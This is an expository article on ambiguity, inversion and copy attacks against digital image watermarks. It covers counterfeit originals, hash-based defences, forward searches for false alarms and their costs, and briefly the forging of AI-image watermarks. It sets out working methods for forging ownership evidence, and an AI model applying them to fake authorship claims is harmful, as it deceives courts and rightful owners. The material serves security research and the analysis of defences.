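# Ambiguity attacks on digital watermarks, from images to trained models

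## What a watermark is meant to prove, and how removal differs from forging

A digital watermark is a signal that an owner hides in a picture, recording or other digital work so that someone with the right key can detect it later. The changes are too small to notice and are copied along with the work. Owners use watermarks mainly to support claims about who owns a work or where it came from. An ambiguity attack undermines such a claim without removing the watermark. The attacker produces a second watermark, with the key and any other evidence the rules require, and shows that the detector finds it in the work too. A judge then faces two claimants, each with a detectable mark. Researchers described the problem for images in the late 1990s, and it has since reappeared for trained neural networks and AI-generated images.

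Watermarking was a young subject when the problem appeared. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, report two publications on it in 1992 and 103 in 1998. They attribute the growth mainly to concern about copyright, since anyone can make a perfect copy of a digital file. They also distinguish watermarks, which are supposed to identify the owner, from fingerprints, which are hidden serial numbers that differ between customers' copies. A fingerprint helps an owner find out which customer leaked a work.

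### The dispute a watermark should settle

*Digital Watermarking and Steganography* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2008) gives the standard example. An artist, Alice, puts a picture on her website with a copyright line under her name. Bob takes the picture, replaces her name with his and claims to own it. Alice could have deposited a copy with the United States Copyright Office beforehand, but at the time that cost about $45 per document, which is expensive for an artist with hundreds of pictures. Showing a judge a negative or early drafts may not settle the dispute, because Bob can make a new negative from the finished picture and fake the drafts, and a picture made on a computer may never have had either. A watermark looks like better evidence because Bob can't see it or crop it off.

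In a simple scheme, Alice embeds a pattern of small random numbers, one for each pixel. She generates the pattern from a secret key and keeps both the key and her unmarked original to herself. Petitcolas and colleagues apply to watermarks a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for ciphers in 1883, that one should assume the opponent knows the method and rely only on the key for security. They think the rule is especially relevant to watermarks meant as evidence, because using a mark in court implies disclosing how it works.

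A cipher key with a few wrong bits is useless, but Cox and colleagues point out that an adversary of a watermark often needs only a key close to the true one, so there are effectively far fewer keys to search. They also advise owners not to distribute the detector widely. Digimarc shipped its detector with Adobe Photoshop, which was a good way to tell honest users whom to contact about a picture but a poor basis for proving ownership, since anybody who can detect a watermark can probably remove it.

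### Embedding, detection and the two kinds of error

The most basic way to embed the pattern is to add it:

marked work = original + kW

Here W is the pattern and k is a number that sets its strength. A larger k makes the watermark easier to detect and also easier to see. To test a picture, the detector multiplies the value x of each pixel by the value of W at the same place and averages the products over all N pixels:

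c = (1/N) Σ xᵢWᵢ

This average, c, is the correlation between the picture and the pattern. Suppose the values of W average zero and their squares average one. If the picture is Alice's marked work, c is the sum of two parts. The first is the average of the original picture times W, which is close to zero because W is random and unrelated to the picture, so the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The second is the average of kW times W. These products are never negative, so they don't cancel, and they average k since the squares of W average one. An unmarked picture therefore scores about 0 and a marked one about k. The detector declares the watermark present when c exceeds a threshold between these values.

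The cancelling is never perfect, so the detector can miss a watermark that is there or raise a false alarm by reporting one that nobody embedded. Cox and colleagues tried the scheme on 2,000 greyscale images, marking each image once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted, so that the sign carried one bit of information. With k at 1 and the threshold at 0.7, they estimated a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000, and the detector missed the watermark in 98 of the 4,000 marked images, none of which had been attacked or even compressed. They consider the false-alarm rate too high for most purposes, but raising the threshold to lower it would cause more misses.

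How low the false alarm rate should be depends on who runs the detector and how often. For DVD video, where millions of players would test discs constantly, the same authors report a consensus on one false alarm in 10¹² frames. For proof of ownership, they think one in a million should be enough because such disputes are rare. That reasoning holds as long as only the court runs the test.

The term "false positive rate" also has two meanings that researchers often confuse. It can mean how often the detector finds a fixed watermark in randomly chosen works, or how often it finds randomly chosen watermarks in a fixed work. Cox and colleagues say that most applications call for the rate over random works, and their experiments show that the two rates can differ a good deal. In an ownership dispute, however, the rate over random watermarks deserves at least as much attention, because Bob has one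 fixed picture and can try as many watermarks as he likes. If one random watermark in a million passes, a million tries should give him about one success, and he doesn't have to disclose the failures.

### Detection with and without the original

The detector just described works from the picture and the pattern alone, which is called blind detection. A DVD player has to work in this way, since no one can supply every player with the unmarked version of every film. A court is better placed. Alice still has her original, and the detector can subtract it from the disputed picture before correlating:

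c = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − originalᵢ)Wᵢ

The original now drops out, along with the error from imperfect cancelling, leaving kW plus any damage the picture has suffered since. The original also helps the detector realign a copy that someone has shifted or rotated. Cox and colleagues call this informed detection; other authors call it private or non-blind detection.

The result is more accurate, but it now depends on a file that a claimant brings to court, and the formula works equally well on any file Bob chooses to call his original.

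*Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith, 2003) describes how most procedures for resolving such disputes work. The judge first tests the disputed work for each side's watermark. If the detector finds only one, that side wins. If it finds both, the judge examines the files that Alice and Bob present as their unmarked originals. If Bob made his "original" from Alice's marked picture, her watermark should still be in his file but his should not be in hers, so the judge can find for Alice. The procedure fails if Bob can make his watermark appear in Alice's original too. Craver and colleagues showed in 1997 that he could do this by subtracting a pattern of his own from her marked picture.

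### Four classes of attack, and a division that cuts across them

Voloshynovskiy, Pereira, Pun and colleagues (2001), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, sort the known attacks into four classes.

Removal attacks aim to remove the watermark so thoroughly that no later processing could recover it. An attacker can treat the watermark as noise and filter it out, or compress the file heavily. Averaging about ten copies of a work, each with a different mark, may also be enough.

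Geometric attacks leave the signal in the work but misalign it. The detector multiplies each pixel by the value of W at the same position, so if the pixels have moved, it multiplies the wrong pairs. A testing program called Stirmark shifts, scales and rotates small regions of a picture by amounts the eye does not notice. A detector that could undo these distortions would find the mark again.

Cryptographic attacks target the secrets in a watermarking scheme. The attacker may search through possible keys, or use a detector's answers to work towards a version of the file in which it detects no watermark.

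The last class in the 2001 scheme, protocol attacks, targets "the entire concept of the watermarking application". It has two members, the copy attack and the inversion attack, which is the name for Craver and colleagues' subtraction. The article defines an attack as processing that may impair detection of the watermark or communication of its message. That definition fits the other classes well but fits protocol attacks badly, because they leave the detector working as designed and instead lead people to draw wrong conclusions from its output.

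For a judge, then, a simpler division is more useful. Removal attacks in the broad sense, which takes in the geometric ones, make a true claim look unsupported. Forging attacks make a watermark appear to support a claim that it should not support. Cryptographic attacks can serve either end, since an attacker who has learned the key can use it to erase a mark or to embed one. Forging is also wider than the textbook's use of "forgery", which means embedding illegitimate watermarks in works that should not contain them. In an ambiguity attack nobody embeds anything. Following the distinctions that Adelsbach and colleagues draw for the two forging attacks, the comparison with removal looks like this:

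| Attack | The attacker starts with | The attacker changes | The judge wrongly concludes that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | a marked work | the marked work | the owner never marked this work |
| Copy | a marked work and a different, unmarked work | the unmarked work | the watermark's owner marked the second work |
| Ambiguity | a marked work | nothing in the work; the attacker only makes up a watermark, a key and, if the detector needs one, an alleged original | the attacker marked this work |

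Someone who removes a watermark has to alter the work, and altering it too much makes it not worth stealing. Designers of robust watermarks rely on this limit. An ambiguity attacker, by contrast, leaves the disputed file unchanged bit for bit, so a judge cannot detect the attack by looking for damage.

Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel (2000), in *Watermark copy attack*, introduced the copy attack, which needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method. The attacker filters the marked picture to estimate the watermark, adjusts the estimate so that it will be invisible in a second picture, and adds it to that picture. Ruhr University Bochum (2025) reported that a single marked picture is also enough to forge the newer "semantic" watermarks that some AI image generators build into a picture as they make it.

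The copy attack depends on much the same estimate of the watermark as one kind of removal attack. Subtracting the estimate from the marked picture may hide the watermark from the detector, and adding it to another picture may make the detector find it there. Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001), in *Attack modelling*, tested two commercial packages and a research method on five images. Every filter they tried removed both packages' watermarks, but copying worked for only one package. The research method, which does not simply add its pattern, resisted copying and kept its watermark in 93 percent of the filtering tests. Five images are very few, and the research method came from the same Geneva group that designed the tests. Even so, the package that resisted copying but not filtering is enough to show that resistance to forging and resistance to removal are separate properties.

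### Why robustness does not settle ownership

*Attacks on Digital Watermarks* defines a watermark as robust if nobody can impair it without also making the work useless, so a test of robustness has to consider damage to both the watermark and the picture. Much of the field's early effort went into this property. The Stirmark benchmark puts a marked image through nine categories of processing, including compression, cropping and rotation, and gives a point whenever the watermark can still be read. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues proposed a tougher benchmark with six categories, five of which test whether the watermark is still readable after an attack and one of which tests whether it can be copied. Neither benchmark includes an ambiguity attack, so a scheme could get a perfect score on both and still be vulnerable to one.

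Even if Alice's watermark were perfectly robust, a positive result would show only that a certain pattern correlates with a certain file above a certain threshold. Linking that pattern to Alice would still require her word or a record kept outside the file. The result would not show when the pattern was added, because a pattern added last night correlates as strongly as one added ten years ago. It also would not rule out the presence of other patterns. If W and V are two unrelated random patterns, a picture of the form original + kW + kV scores about k against each of them, and the detector gives the same result for W whether or not V is present.

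Robustness can even make the judge's task harder. A robust detector has to recognise a watermark in a file that has been compressed, filtered or marked a second time. Adelsbach and colleagues point out that this tolerance causes a problem when Bob has derived a false original from Alice's marked picture. Her watermark survives in his false original. But his watermark is detectable in the disputed marked picture, and because her true original can pass for a manipulated version of that picture, the detector finds his watermark in her original too. Each side can then accuse the other of starting from a marked copy, and the detector can't show whose watermark came first.

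## The counterfeit original of Craver and colleagues, 1997–1998

In the early 1990s researchers generally assumed that a robust watermark would settle a dispute like Alice's. Adelsbach and Sadeghi, in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*, describe the common belief that authors could embed their identity in every work before publishing it, and later prove authorship by showing that the mark was present. Early papers concentrated on making marks hard to remove and left open how a judge would decide a case. Hartung and Kutter's 1999 survey, *Multimedia Watermarking Techniques*, still defines a watermark as information embedded in such a way that it "cannot be removed".

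The belief depends on the premise that a detector will find a watermark in a picture only if somebody embedded it there. There was little reason to question this in these papers, but it fails when the claimant supplies the original that the detector uses.

Scott Craver, Nasir Memon, Boon-Lock Yeo and Minerva Yeung made this point in *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?*, a paper for a February 1997 conference in San Jose held by SPIE, the optical engineering society. They had first issued it as an IBM research report. In a May 1998 journal article, *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques*, Craver, Memon and colleagues concluded that in certain applications the watermarking schemes of the time could not, on their own, establish who rightfully owned a work.

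Craver's web page for *Can Invisible Watermarks Resolve Rightful Ownerships?* lists several names for the attack: "ambiguity attack", "inversion attack", "Craver attack", "IBM attack" and, among people at IBM, "RSS attack". "Inversion attack" fits the subtraction best, because "ambiguity attack" also covers other ways of producing a second detectable watermark.

### Subtracting a watermark that nobody added

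Call Alice's original picture I and her pattern A. She publishes I + A. Bob downloads the published picture, makes up a pattern B of his own and subtracts it:

counterfeit original = I + A − B

He then tells the judge that this file is his original and that he made the picture everyone has seen by adding his watermark B to it. His claim fits the arithmetic, since (I + A − B) + B = I + A. Wolfgang and Delp (2007), in *A Watermarking Technique for Digital Imagery*, a 1997 paper that Purdue University reissued ten years later, point out that Bob can do this without access to the true original. He doesn't need to know A either. Because B is as faint as any other watermark, his counterfeit looks as good as Alice's file.

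An eight-pixel picture is enough to show what the judge would find. Let A and B be sequences of +1 and −1 that agree in four places and differ in four, so that their position-by-position products sum to zero and the two are uncorrelated.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original, I | 120 | 122 | 125 | 130 | 128 | 124 | 121 | 119 |
| Alice's pattern, A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
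| Published picture, I + A | 121 | 123 | 126 | 131 | 127 | 123 | 120 | 118 |
| Bob's pattern, B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Bob's counterfeit, I + A − B | 120 | 124 | 125 | 132 | 126 | 124 | 119 | 119 |

Bob's counterfeit never differs from Alice's original by more than two grey levels. Suppose the judge uses informed detection with each claimant's own original and, to keep the numbers whole, sums the products instead of averaging them. A watermark at full strength then scores 8, and an absent one scores 0.

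| Test | File minus the claimant's original | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's mark in the published picture | (I + A) − I = A | 8 |
| Bob's mark in the published picture | (I + A) − (I + A − B) = B | 8 |
| Alice's mark in Bob's original | (I + A − B) − I = A − B | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Bob's mark in Alice's original | I − (I + A − B) = B − A | 8 − 0 = 8 |

The detector finds B in Alice's original, even though she has never let anyone touch it, because the detector measures only how her file differs from Bob's. Bob took B out of his file, so by comparison hers has B in it.

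Real patterns are random and seldom exactly uncorrelated, but this changes the scores very little. In a 512-by-512-pixel picture, a full-strength mark of this kind would score 262,144, and two unrelated patterns would typically correlate by about 512, the square root of that number. The last two scores would therefore differ from the first two by about 0.2 percent.

### Why comparing the originals does not break the tie

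Comparing the originals catches a thief who only adds a watermark. If Bob embeds B in Alice's published picture and presents I + A as his original, her mark scores 8 in his original, but his scores 0 in hers.

Subtraction removes this difference. If P is the published picture, Alice's original is P − A and Bob's is P − B, so the two claims have the same form. They differ in the order of events. Alice started with her original and calculated P, while Bob started with P and calculated his original. None of the four tests measures that order. Adding claimants wouldn't help, since a third person could present P − C and tie with both of them.

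An expert might look for traces of the subtraction. Bob's counterfeit contains both A and −B on top of the picture's natural noise, so it should be slightly noisier than a true original. But watermarks are designed to be hard to distinguish from that noise, and Bob can smooth his file before he presents it.

Besides hiding the traces, smoothing could win Bob the dispute. If he filtered A out of his copy completely, he would have I and could present I − B as his original. Alice's mark would then score 0 in his original while his would still score 8 in hers, and a judge comparing the originals would find for Bob. He could explain A in the published picture by saying that Alice had stolen his marked work and added her own watermark. Alice therefore still needs a robust mark, but against this attack robustness can at best secure her a tie.

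Wolfgang and Delp tried to measure how well their watermark withstood the attack, but their experiment tested the wrong thing. They marked six colour photographs, embedded a second watermark in each and then tested for the first. Their score measured the difference between a picture's correlation with the watermark and that of the owner's stored marked copy, averaged over small blocks, so a low score meant a match. They counted anything under 10 as fully authentic. The six photographs scored between 3.1 and 5.9, which they took as a sign that the first watermark was still there.

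They had added the second watermark, whereas the attack subtracts it. This hardly matters with their score, which ignores the sign of the departure. But the result corresponds to the third test in the table, Alice's mark in Bob's original, which Bob can concede. The case depends on whether Bob's mark appears in Alice's original, which they did not test. Their score is also a weak guide to whether a watermark is present, because the unmarked photographs also scored under 10, between 4.0 and 8.7. Elsewhere in the paper they accept that the attack works against their scheme and suggest dating the original as one remedy.

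### When the detector does not use an original

The simplest form of the attack would fail against a blind detector, because Bob's random pattern would score close to zero in the published picture, whatever file he calls his original. To succeed, he has to choose a pattern that fits the picture.

Ten months after the San Jose conference, Mintzer, Lotspiech and Morimoto of IBM described this possibility in a footnote to *Safeguarding Digital Library Contents and Users* (1997). They wrote that many schemes "can be run in reverse", meaning that someone can use a picture's natural noise to calculate a key that looks like a valid watermark. The watermark could then carry any message, including a claim that the picture belongs to a publisher who has no right to it.

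The calculation is simple for a correlation detector. Bob filters the published picture to keep only its fine grain, then makes a pattern by writing +1 wherever the grain is brighter than its surroundings and −1 wherever it is darker. The product of grain and pattern is positive at nearly every pixel, so the products add up and the detector reports a strong match. Most of that grain was already in Alice's original, so the detector finds Bob's mark there too. Bob can also subtract a faint copy of the pattern from the published picture to make a counterfeit original, which still contains Alice's mark.

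This shortcut works only if the judge accepts any pattern Bob writes down. If a standard generator must produce the pattern from a key, Bob has to search for a key whose pattern happens to fit. How long that takes depends on the false-alarm rate over random watermarks, but a computer can make even a million tries quickly.

### Invertible and quasi-invertible schemes

Craver and colleagues call a watermarking scheme invertible if someone can feasibly work backwards from a marked picture to a counterfeit original and a watermark, where embedding the watermark in the counterfeit reproduces the marked picture exactly. The counterfeit must look like the marked picture, and the scheme must allow the watermark.

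These conditions rule out trivial cases. Without the first, Bob could present a blank page as his original and call the entire picture his watermark. Requiring the calculation to be feasible matters just as much, because with unlimited time Bob could try every key. Whether a scheme is invertible therefore depends partly on computing power. Li and Chang (2004) likewise count a scheme as invertible only if Bob can find his watermark "successfully and efficiently".

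For a scheme to be quasi-invertible, the detector only has to find Bob's watermark in the published picture when given his counterfeit as the original. Embedding the watermark in the counterfeit need not reproduce the published picture exactly. This looser condition is the one that matters in court, since the judge runs the detector and may never ask Bob to repeat the embedding.

The difference becomes clear in the attack on the best-known scheme of the time, the spread-spectrum watermark that Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian, Tom Leighton and Talal Shamoon published in 1996. Their method converts the picture into frequency components, the coarse and fine waves of brightness that add up to the image. It then marks the largest components, typically 1,000 of them, because nobody can damage these much without spoiling the picture. Each component v changes by a small proportion:

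v′ = v(1 + αa)

Here a is a random number from Alice's secret sequence, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and α, the strength of the mark, is about 0.1. To detect the mark, Alice compares the components of a disputed picture with those of her original to estimate the sequence, then correlates the estimate with the true sequence.

Bob can invert this method even though Petitcolas and colleagues class it as a "private" system, one that needs both the original and the watermark and returns only a yes or no. They say such systems might be expected to be more robust than others because they reveal very little and depend on secret material.

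He makes up a sequence of his own and divides where Alice multiplied:

counterfeit component = v(1 + αa) / (1 + αb)

If a component is 200, α is 0.1 and Alice's number is 0.8, she publishes 216. If Bob's number is −0.5, he divides 216 by 0.95 and puts about 227.4 in his counterfeit. Multiplying that by 0.95 returns 216, as his story requires. Because α is small, the quotient is close to v(1 + αa − αb), so Bob has in effect added Alice's sequence and subtracted his own, as in the picture of eight pixels.

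The scores change a little because this detector divides the correlation by the length of the recovered sequence (the square root of the sum of its squares). With 1,000 components, each party's mark scores about √1000, or 32, in the published picture. The detector recovers from the rival's original roughly the difference between the two sequences. This difference is longer, so the score falls to about 1000/√2000, or 22. An unrelated sequence would nearly always score between −3 and 3, so both marks pass easily in both pictures, with the same scores for each party.

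The division may not be exactly reversible. Bob has to round his pixels to whole numbers before he saves the file. The division may also change the ranking of the components, so that the 1,000 largest in his counterfeit are not quite the ones Alice marked. If he embedded his watermark in the counterfeit again, the result might then differ slightly from the published picture, and a strict judge could call the scheme non-invertible. The difference would hardly affect detection, because the designers built the detector to recognise a watermark after compression and filtering, which do far more damage than rounding.

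Making the embedding step impossible to undo exactly is not enough to stop the attack. Petitcolas and colleagues report that the attack in the 1998 article defeated a strictly non-invertible scheme, because an inverse "needs only be approximated".

### Whom the deadlock helps

Adelsbach and Sadeghi call the outcome an authorship deadlock. Bob has a watermark, a key and an original, and Alice has no other kind of evidence, so the judge cannot choose between them.

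A deadlock hurts Alice more than Bob. Courts generally expect the person who brings a claim to prove it, so if Alice sues and the evidence is evenly balanced, Bob can keep using the picture without proving that he made it.

The possibility of forgery also gives an accused person a defence. Mintzer and colleagues complain that the wildest enthusiasts imagined watermarks proving guilt in court as "the new digital DNA", a comparison that one company had tried to evoke with a trademark. They reply that a defendant can always call the mark a forgery unless watermarks are proof against attack. They think the value of watermarks is mainly economic. A library that finds a reader's mark on a leaked file can cancel that reader's card without proving anything to a judge, and a pirate may decide that removing a mark is more trouble than the work is worth. This is a sensible argument for the library,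 which decides for itself whom to serve, but it doesn't help Alice, who needs to persuade a stranger.

### A better watermark or a dated record

Craver and colleagues concluded that a watermark meant to prove ownership must use a non-invertible scheme. Petitcolas and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that marking should lose information, so that nobody can approximate its inverse closely enough to counterfeit an original. To achieve this, Craver's group proposed making the watermark depend on a hash of the original, a short digest that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Other researchers later broke that construction. Adelsbach and Sadeghi make the more general criticism that the group proved neither that its constructions were non-invertible nor that non-invertibility would be enough to resolve disputes.

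Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja drew the lesson more broadly in *Digital Image Watermarking*, where they set out to find the necessary and sufficient requirements for any scheme to establish ownership.

In what they call an alternative interpretation, Petitcolas and colleagues think that watermarks have to be part of a larger system, which may include timestamping and notarisation. In their account, the attack succeeds because many schemes have no built-in way to tell which of two watermarks came first, and because the owner has "no other proof of ownership". Their pirate has even registered his watermark. Registration links a pattern to a person but does not show whether or when that person marked a particular picture.

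This reading fits the arithmetic well. If P − A and P − B have the same form and differ only in the order of events, the missing evidence is a reliable record of that order. Alice could deposit a dated copy of her original before publishing, and Bob could not have deposited one as early because he had nothing until she published.

The remedy reduces what the watermark contributes, because a dated copy of the original is good evidence by itself and may be enough for Alice to win. She might still want a watermark to help her find her work. Mintzer and colleagues suggest that an owner can search the web automatically for marked pictures, even after someone has slightly altered them.

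The larger system around a watermark can also have weaknesses. Petitcolas and colleagues describe an attack on one of the most widely used picture-marking products, which gave each subscriber a public identity number and a two-digit password. The attacker used a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, to switch off the password check, and could then mark pictures in any subscriber's name without any calculation with patterns. A similar method bypassed the check that stopped the program from marking a picture that already had a watermark, so an attacker could replace the existing mark.

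The difficulty with non-invertibility is that it may not last as long as the copyright. Copyright typically lasts for 50 to 70 years after the artist's death, and Petitcolas and colleagues warn that someone may attack today's protection with the computers of a century from now. An inversion that is infeasible when Alice publishes might be easy by the time her heirs go to court. Faster computers would not weaken the evidence of a paper copy in a notary's safe.

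Like a deposit at the Copyright Office, however, a dated record requires Alice to act before she publishes and to pay for every picture. It can do little for pictures already in circulation, because Bob can have his counterfeit dated as soon as he makes it. If someone could build a non-invertible scheme, Alice would not need such a record, and a judge could decide from the files alone.

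## Deriving the watermark from the original, and why that failed, 1997–2006

Bob's subtraction works because he can choose his pattern first and then make an original to suit it. Craver's group tried to prevent this. In 1997, *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* proposed non-invertible schemes, in which a claimant must compute the watermark from the original.

### A watermark computed from a hash

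Li and Memon describe the method in *Security Models of Digital Watermarking*. Alice applies a one-way hash function to her original picture and gets a short string of bits. She uses a pseudo-random number generator to expand the string into a pattern as large as the picture, then embeds the pattern. In a dispute, she hands over the original. The judge repeats the calculation to check that her pattern comes from that file, and only then runs the detector.

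If h is the hash and G the generator, Alice's pattern is A = G(h(I)) and she publishes P = I + A. Bob has to find a pattern B that satisfies

B = G(h(P − B))

The attacker faces a circular problem. If he picks the watermark pattern B first, his counterfeit original is the published picture P minus B, and the hash of that file will almost certainly produce some other pattern. If he picks the original first, the hash gives him a pattern, but there is no reason for P to contain it. Changing a single pixel of the original changes the whole pattern, so he cannot adjust the file gradually until it fits the pattern.

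Cox and colleagues demonstrated the kind of attack the rule is supposed to prevent. They attacked a blind detector with a pattern built from the published picture. They added random noise to the picture, split the result into waves of different frequencies, gave each wave a random strength but kept its position, and recombined the waves. The resulting pattern looked like noise, but its correlation with the published picture was 0.968, about the same as that of the owner's genuine mark. They then subtracted 99.5 percent of the pattern from the picture to make the counterfeit original. Subtracting all of it would have left a correlation of exactly zero, which might have made a judge suspicious.

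This pattern fails the hash rule because no generator produced it from a hash. Cox and colleagues accept that an attacker may find a random pattern with a high correlation in reasonable time, but they call it "virtually impossible" to find one that also comes from the hash of the false original.

### Encrypting the original, or leaving it out

Lintian Qiao and Klara Nahrstedt of the University of Illinois used a cipher in place of the hash. In his thesis, *Multimedia Security and Copyright Protection* (1998), Qiao describes encrypting the original data with a standard cipher such as DES and using the output to construct the watermark. He developed versions for images, video and audio. The video version put the mark directly into the compressed MPEG stream, so the video did not have to be decoded and re-encoded.

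Qiao and Nahrstedt (1998), in *Watermarking Methods for MPEG Encoded Video*, complained that one of the two existing solutions to the ownership problem lacked a formal proof and that the other was easy to defeat. They offered a proof that their own scheme was non-invertible, but Adelsbach and colleagues later judged that proof flawed.

Other researchers blamed the detector's use of the original. In *Non-invertible statistical wavelet watermarking* (1998), Nicchiotti and Ottaviani argued that this use makes a scheme invertible and allows false originals. Wenjun Zeng and Bede Liu had raised the ownership problem at a conference in 1997. Their longer article, *A statistical watermark detection technique without using original images* (1999), described situations in which many schemes of the time failed to settle ownership, set out requirements for a valid scheme, and developed a detector that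 does not need the original.

Qiao and Nahrstedt argued almost the opposite, showing that schemes that verify without the original are also invertible. Both sides were partly right, because Bob can attack either kind of detector.

### Two requirements for proving ownership

Ratakonda and colleagues tried to settle the matter with two requirements, which they considered necessary and together sufficient. First, nobody can erase the owner's watermark without visibly damaging the picture. Second, the owner has a copy in which nobody else can show a watermark. This copy may contain the owner's own watermark.

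Their argument for sufficiency assumes that Alice has such a clean copy and has only ever distributed marked ones. Bob can match her evidence only by producing a copy without her mark. Every copy he can get contains it, and by the first requirement he can't remove it, so Alice wins.

The argument holds if both requirements are met, but Ratakonda and colleagues admit that the second is hard to check because it concerns every watermark that anyone might ever produce. They found no satisfactory argument that the improvements proposed by Craver's group would meet it. They advised limiting the number of "flexible parameters", the detector inputs that a claimant is free to choose. A claimant who supplies an original can choose the value of every pixel in it, but if the detector uses only the picture and a pattern from a standard generator, the claimant can choose only the seed, the number that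 starts the generator.

They recommended a scheme of this kind, by Piva and colleagues, which skips a picture's 16,000 coarsest frequency components and adds a random sequence to the next 25,000. It initially failed the first requirement. Those 25,000 components are usually small, and a noise-reduction program that Ratakonda and colleagues had helped to develop erased the mark while leaving the picture in good condition. Skipping only the first 1,000 components made the mark much harder to remove, even though they halved its strength to keep it invisible.

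They were too confident about the second requirement, reasoning that Bob's seed has almost no chance of matching Alice's. Bob doesn't need her seed, because he can search for another one whose pattern happens to fit the picture.

### Searching for a false alarm

The same weakness undermines the hash rule. Craver's group conjectured that Bob would first have to find a detectable pattern and then invert the hash to find an original that produces it. In 1999 Mahalingam Ramkumar and Ali Akansu pointed out that he can work forwards instead. As Li and Memon describe the attack, he changes the published picture slightly, hashes the result to get a watermark and checks whether the detector finds that watermark. If it doesn't, he tries a different change.

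Each watermark the attacker tries satisfies the rule, because he computes it from his candidate original exactly as Alice computed hers. He then only needs the detector to raise a false alarm for one of them.

The eight-pixel picture from the inversion attack shows why this is easier than inverting the hash. Suppose each of Bob's candidates differs from the published picture by one grey level, up or down, at every pixel, which gives him 2⁸ = 256 candidates. Hashing each one yields an effectively random row of eight signs. The detector subtracts the candidate from the published picture, multiplies the differences by the signs and adds up the products. The sum is 8 if all the signs match those of the differences and 6 if seven do. If the judge accepts 6 or more, nine of the 256 possible rows will pass, and Bob should succeed after about 28 tries. He would need about 256 tries to find a candidate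 whose hash produces one particular row chosen in advance.

For a full-sized picture, the forward search takes far fewer tries than inverting the hash. Finding a file with a given 160-bit hash takes about 2¹⁶⁰ tries by brute force, and a longer hash would take more. Hash length doesn't affect the forward search, which depends only on how many patterns the detector accepts.

If the false-alarm rate is p, Bob needs 1/p tries on average. *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes* (Li and Chang, 2004) gives 2⁻¹⁰ as an example of a high rate, and at that rate he needs about a thousand tries. At 2⁻⁴⁰ he needs about 1.1 trillion. His chance of success within 1/p tries is only about 63 percent, but 4.6 times as many tries raise it to 99 percent.

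If his computer can test 1,000 candidates a second, the search takes about a second at a false-positive rate of 2⁻¹⁰. It takes about 17 minutes at one in a million, the rate that Cox and colleagues consider adequate for proof of ownership. At 2⁻⁴⁰ it takes 35 years, or 13 days with 1,000 such computers.

The spread-spectrum detector described in the last section shows how the judge's threshold affects these times. The scores of unrelated sequences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the false-alarm rate falls steeply as the threshold rises:

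| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Expected search at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | under a second |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | half a minute |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 hour |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 12 days |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | 25 years |

Alice's undamaged mark scores about 32 on this scale, so a threshold well above 7 would still detect it. But compressing, cropping and filtering the picture can reduce her mark's score to 6 or 7. A judge who lowers the threshold to recognise the damaged mark also shortens Bob's search.

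### What the search requires

Adelsbach and colleagues described a general form of the attack that covers both the hash and DES schemes. In these schemes, a watermark is valid only if a standard one-way procedure produced it from the original, a string identifying the claimant, and a key. The claimant must disclose all three so that the judge can repeat the calculation. Bob picks an original, a string and a key, runs the procedure forwards, and tests the result. If the detector doesn't find the mark, he discards all three and starts again. Where the rules let him choose the key, he can keep the same false original and change only the key.

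For this to work, Bob must be able to run the procedure as often as he likes without anyone's permission, and to run the detector or a good imitation of it. This is a reasonable assumption if the method is public, as Kerckhoffs's rule recommends, because Bob supplies the false original and the key himself. The judge must also accept any file that looks enough like the disputed picture as a possible original. For a 512-by-512 picture, choosing whether to change the last bit of each pixel gives Bob 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ candidates.

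The relevant false-alarm rate is again the one over random watermarks. Adelsbach and colleagues add that the search depends on how the procedure's outputs are distributed. For instance, if the outputs cluster around patterns that resemble parts of real pictures, Bob may need far fewer tries than expected.

The search shows only that a scheme is quasi-invertible, because embedding Bob's mark in his false original would not reproduce the published picture exactly. Bob also can't test for his mark in Alice's original, which he has never seen. With a blind detector this hardly matters, since her original is almost identical to the published picture and should give almost the same score. With informed detection, his mark might pass in the published picture and narrowly fail in her original, so he should keep searching until his score is comfortably above the threshold.

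Bob may not need a brute-force search either, because the published attacks on both hash-based schemes from Craver's group are more efficient, according to Adelsbach and colleagues.

### Making the search more expensive

Ramkumar and Akansu proposed an improved scheme along with their attack. As Li and Memon describe it, a claimant must present the original as part of the proof, and an attacker must ensure that the true owner's watermark is undetectable in the false original. Every claim must therefore pass the comparison of originals, which judges had used to break ties.

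Li and Memon conclude that the condition makes a simple random search infeasible. All of Bob's candidates are slightly altered copies of a picture that contains Alice's mark, and if the mark is robust, slight alterations won't remove it. He would have to find a change that causes a false alarm for his own mark and also erases hers.

A more capable Bob could do the two tasks one after the other. If he can filter Alice's mark out of the published picture without spoiling the picture, he can start all his candidates from the clean result, and the expected number of tries falls back to 1/p. The improved scheme is therefore only as strong as the watermark is robust, and the noise-reduction program that defeated Piva's original scheme shows that robustness can't be assumed. If the judge applies the same condition to both sides, Bob might still get a deadlock by finding a mark that the detector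 also reports in Alice's original, so that neither claim meets the condition.

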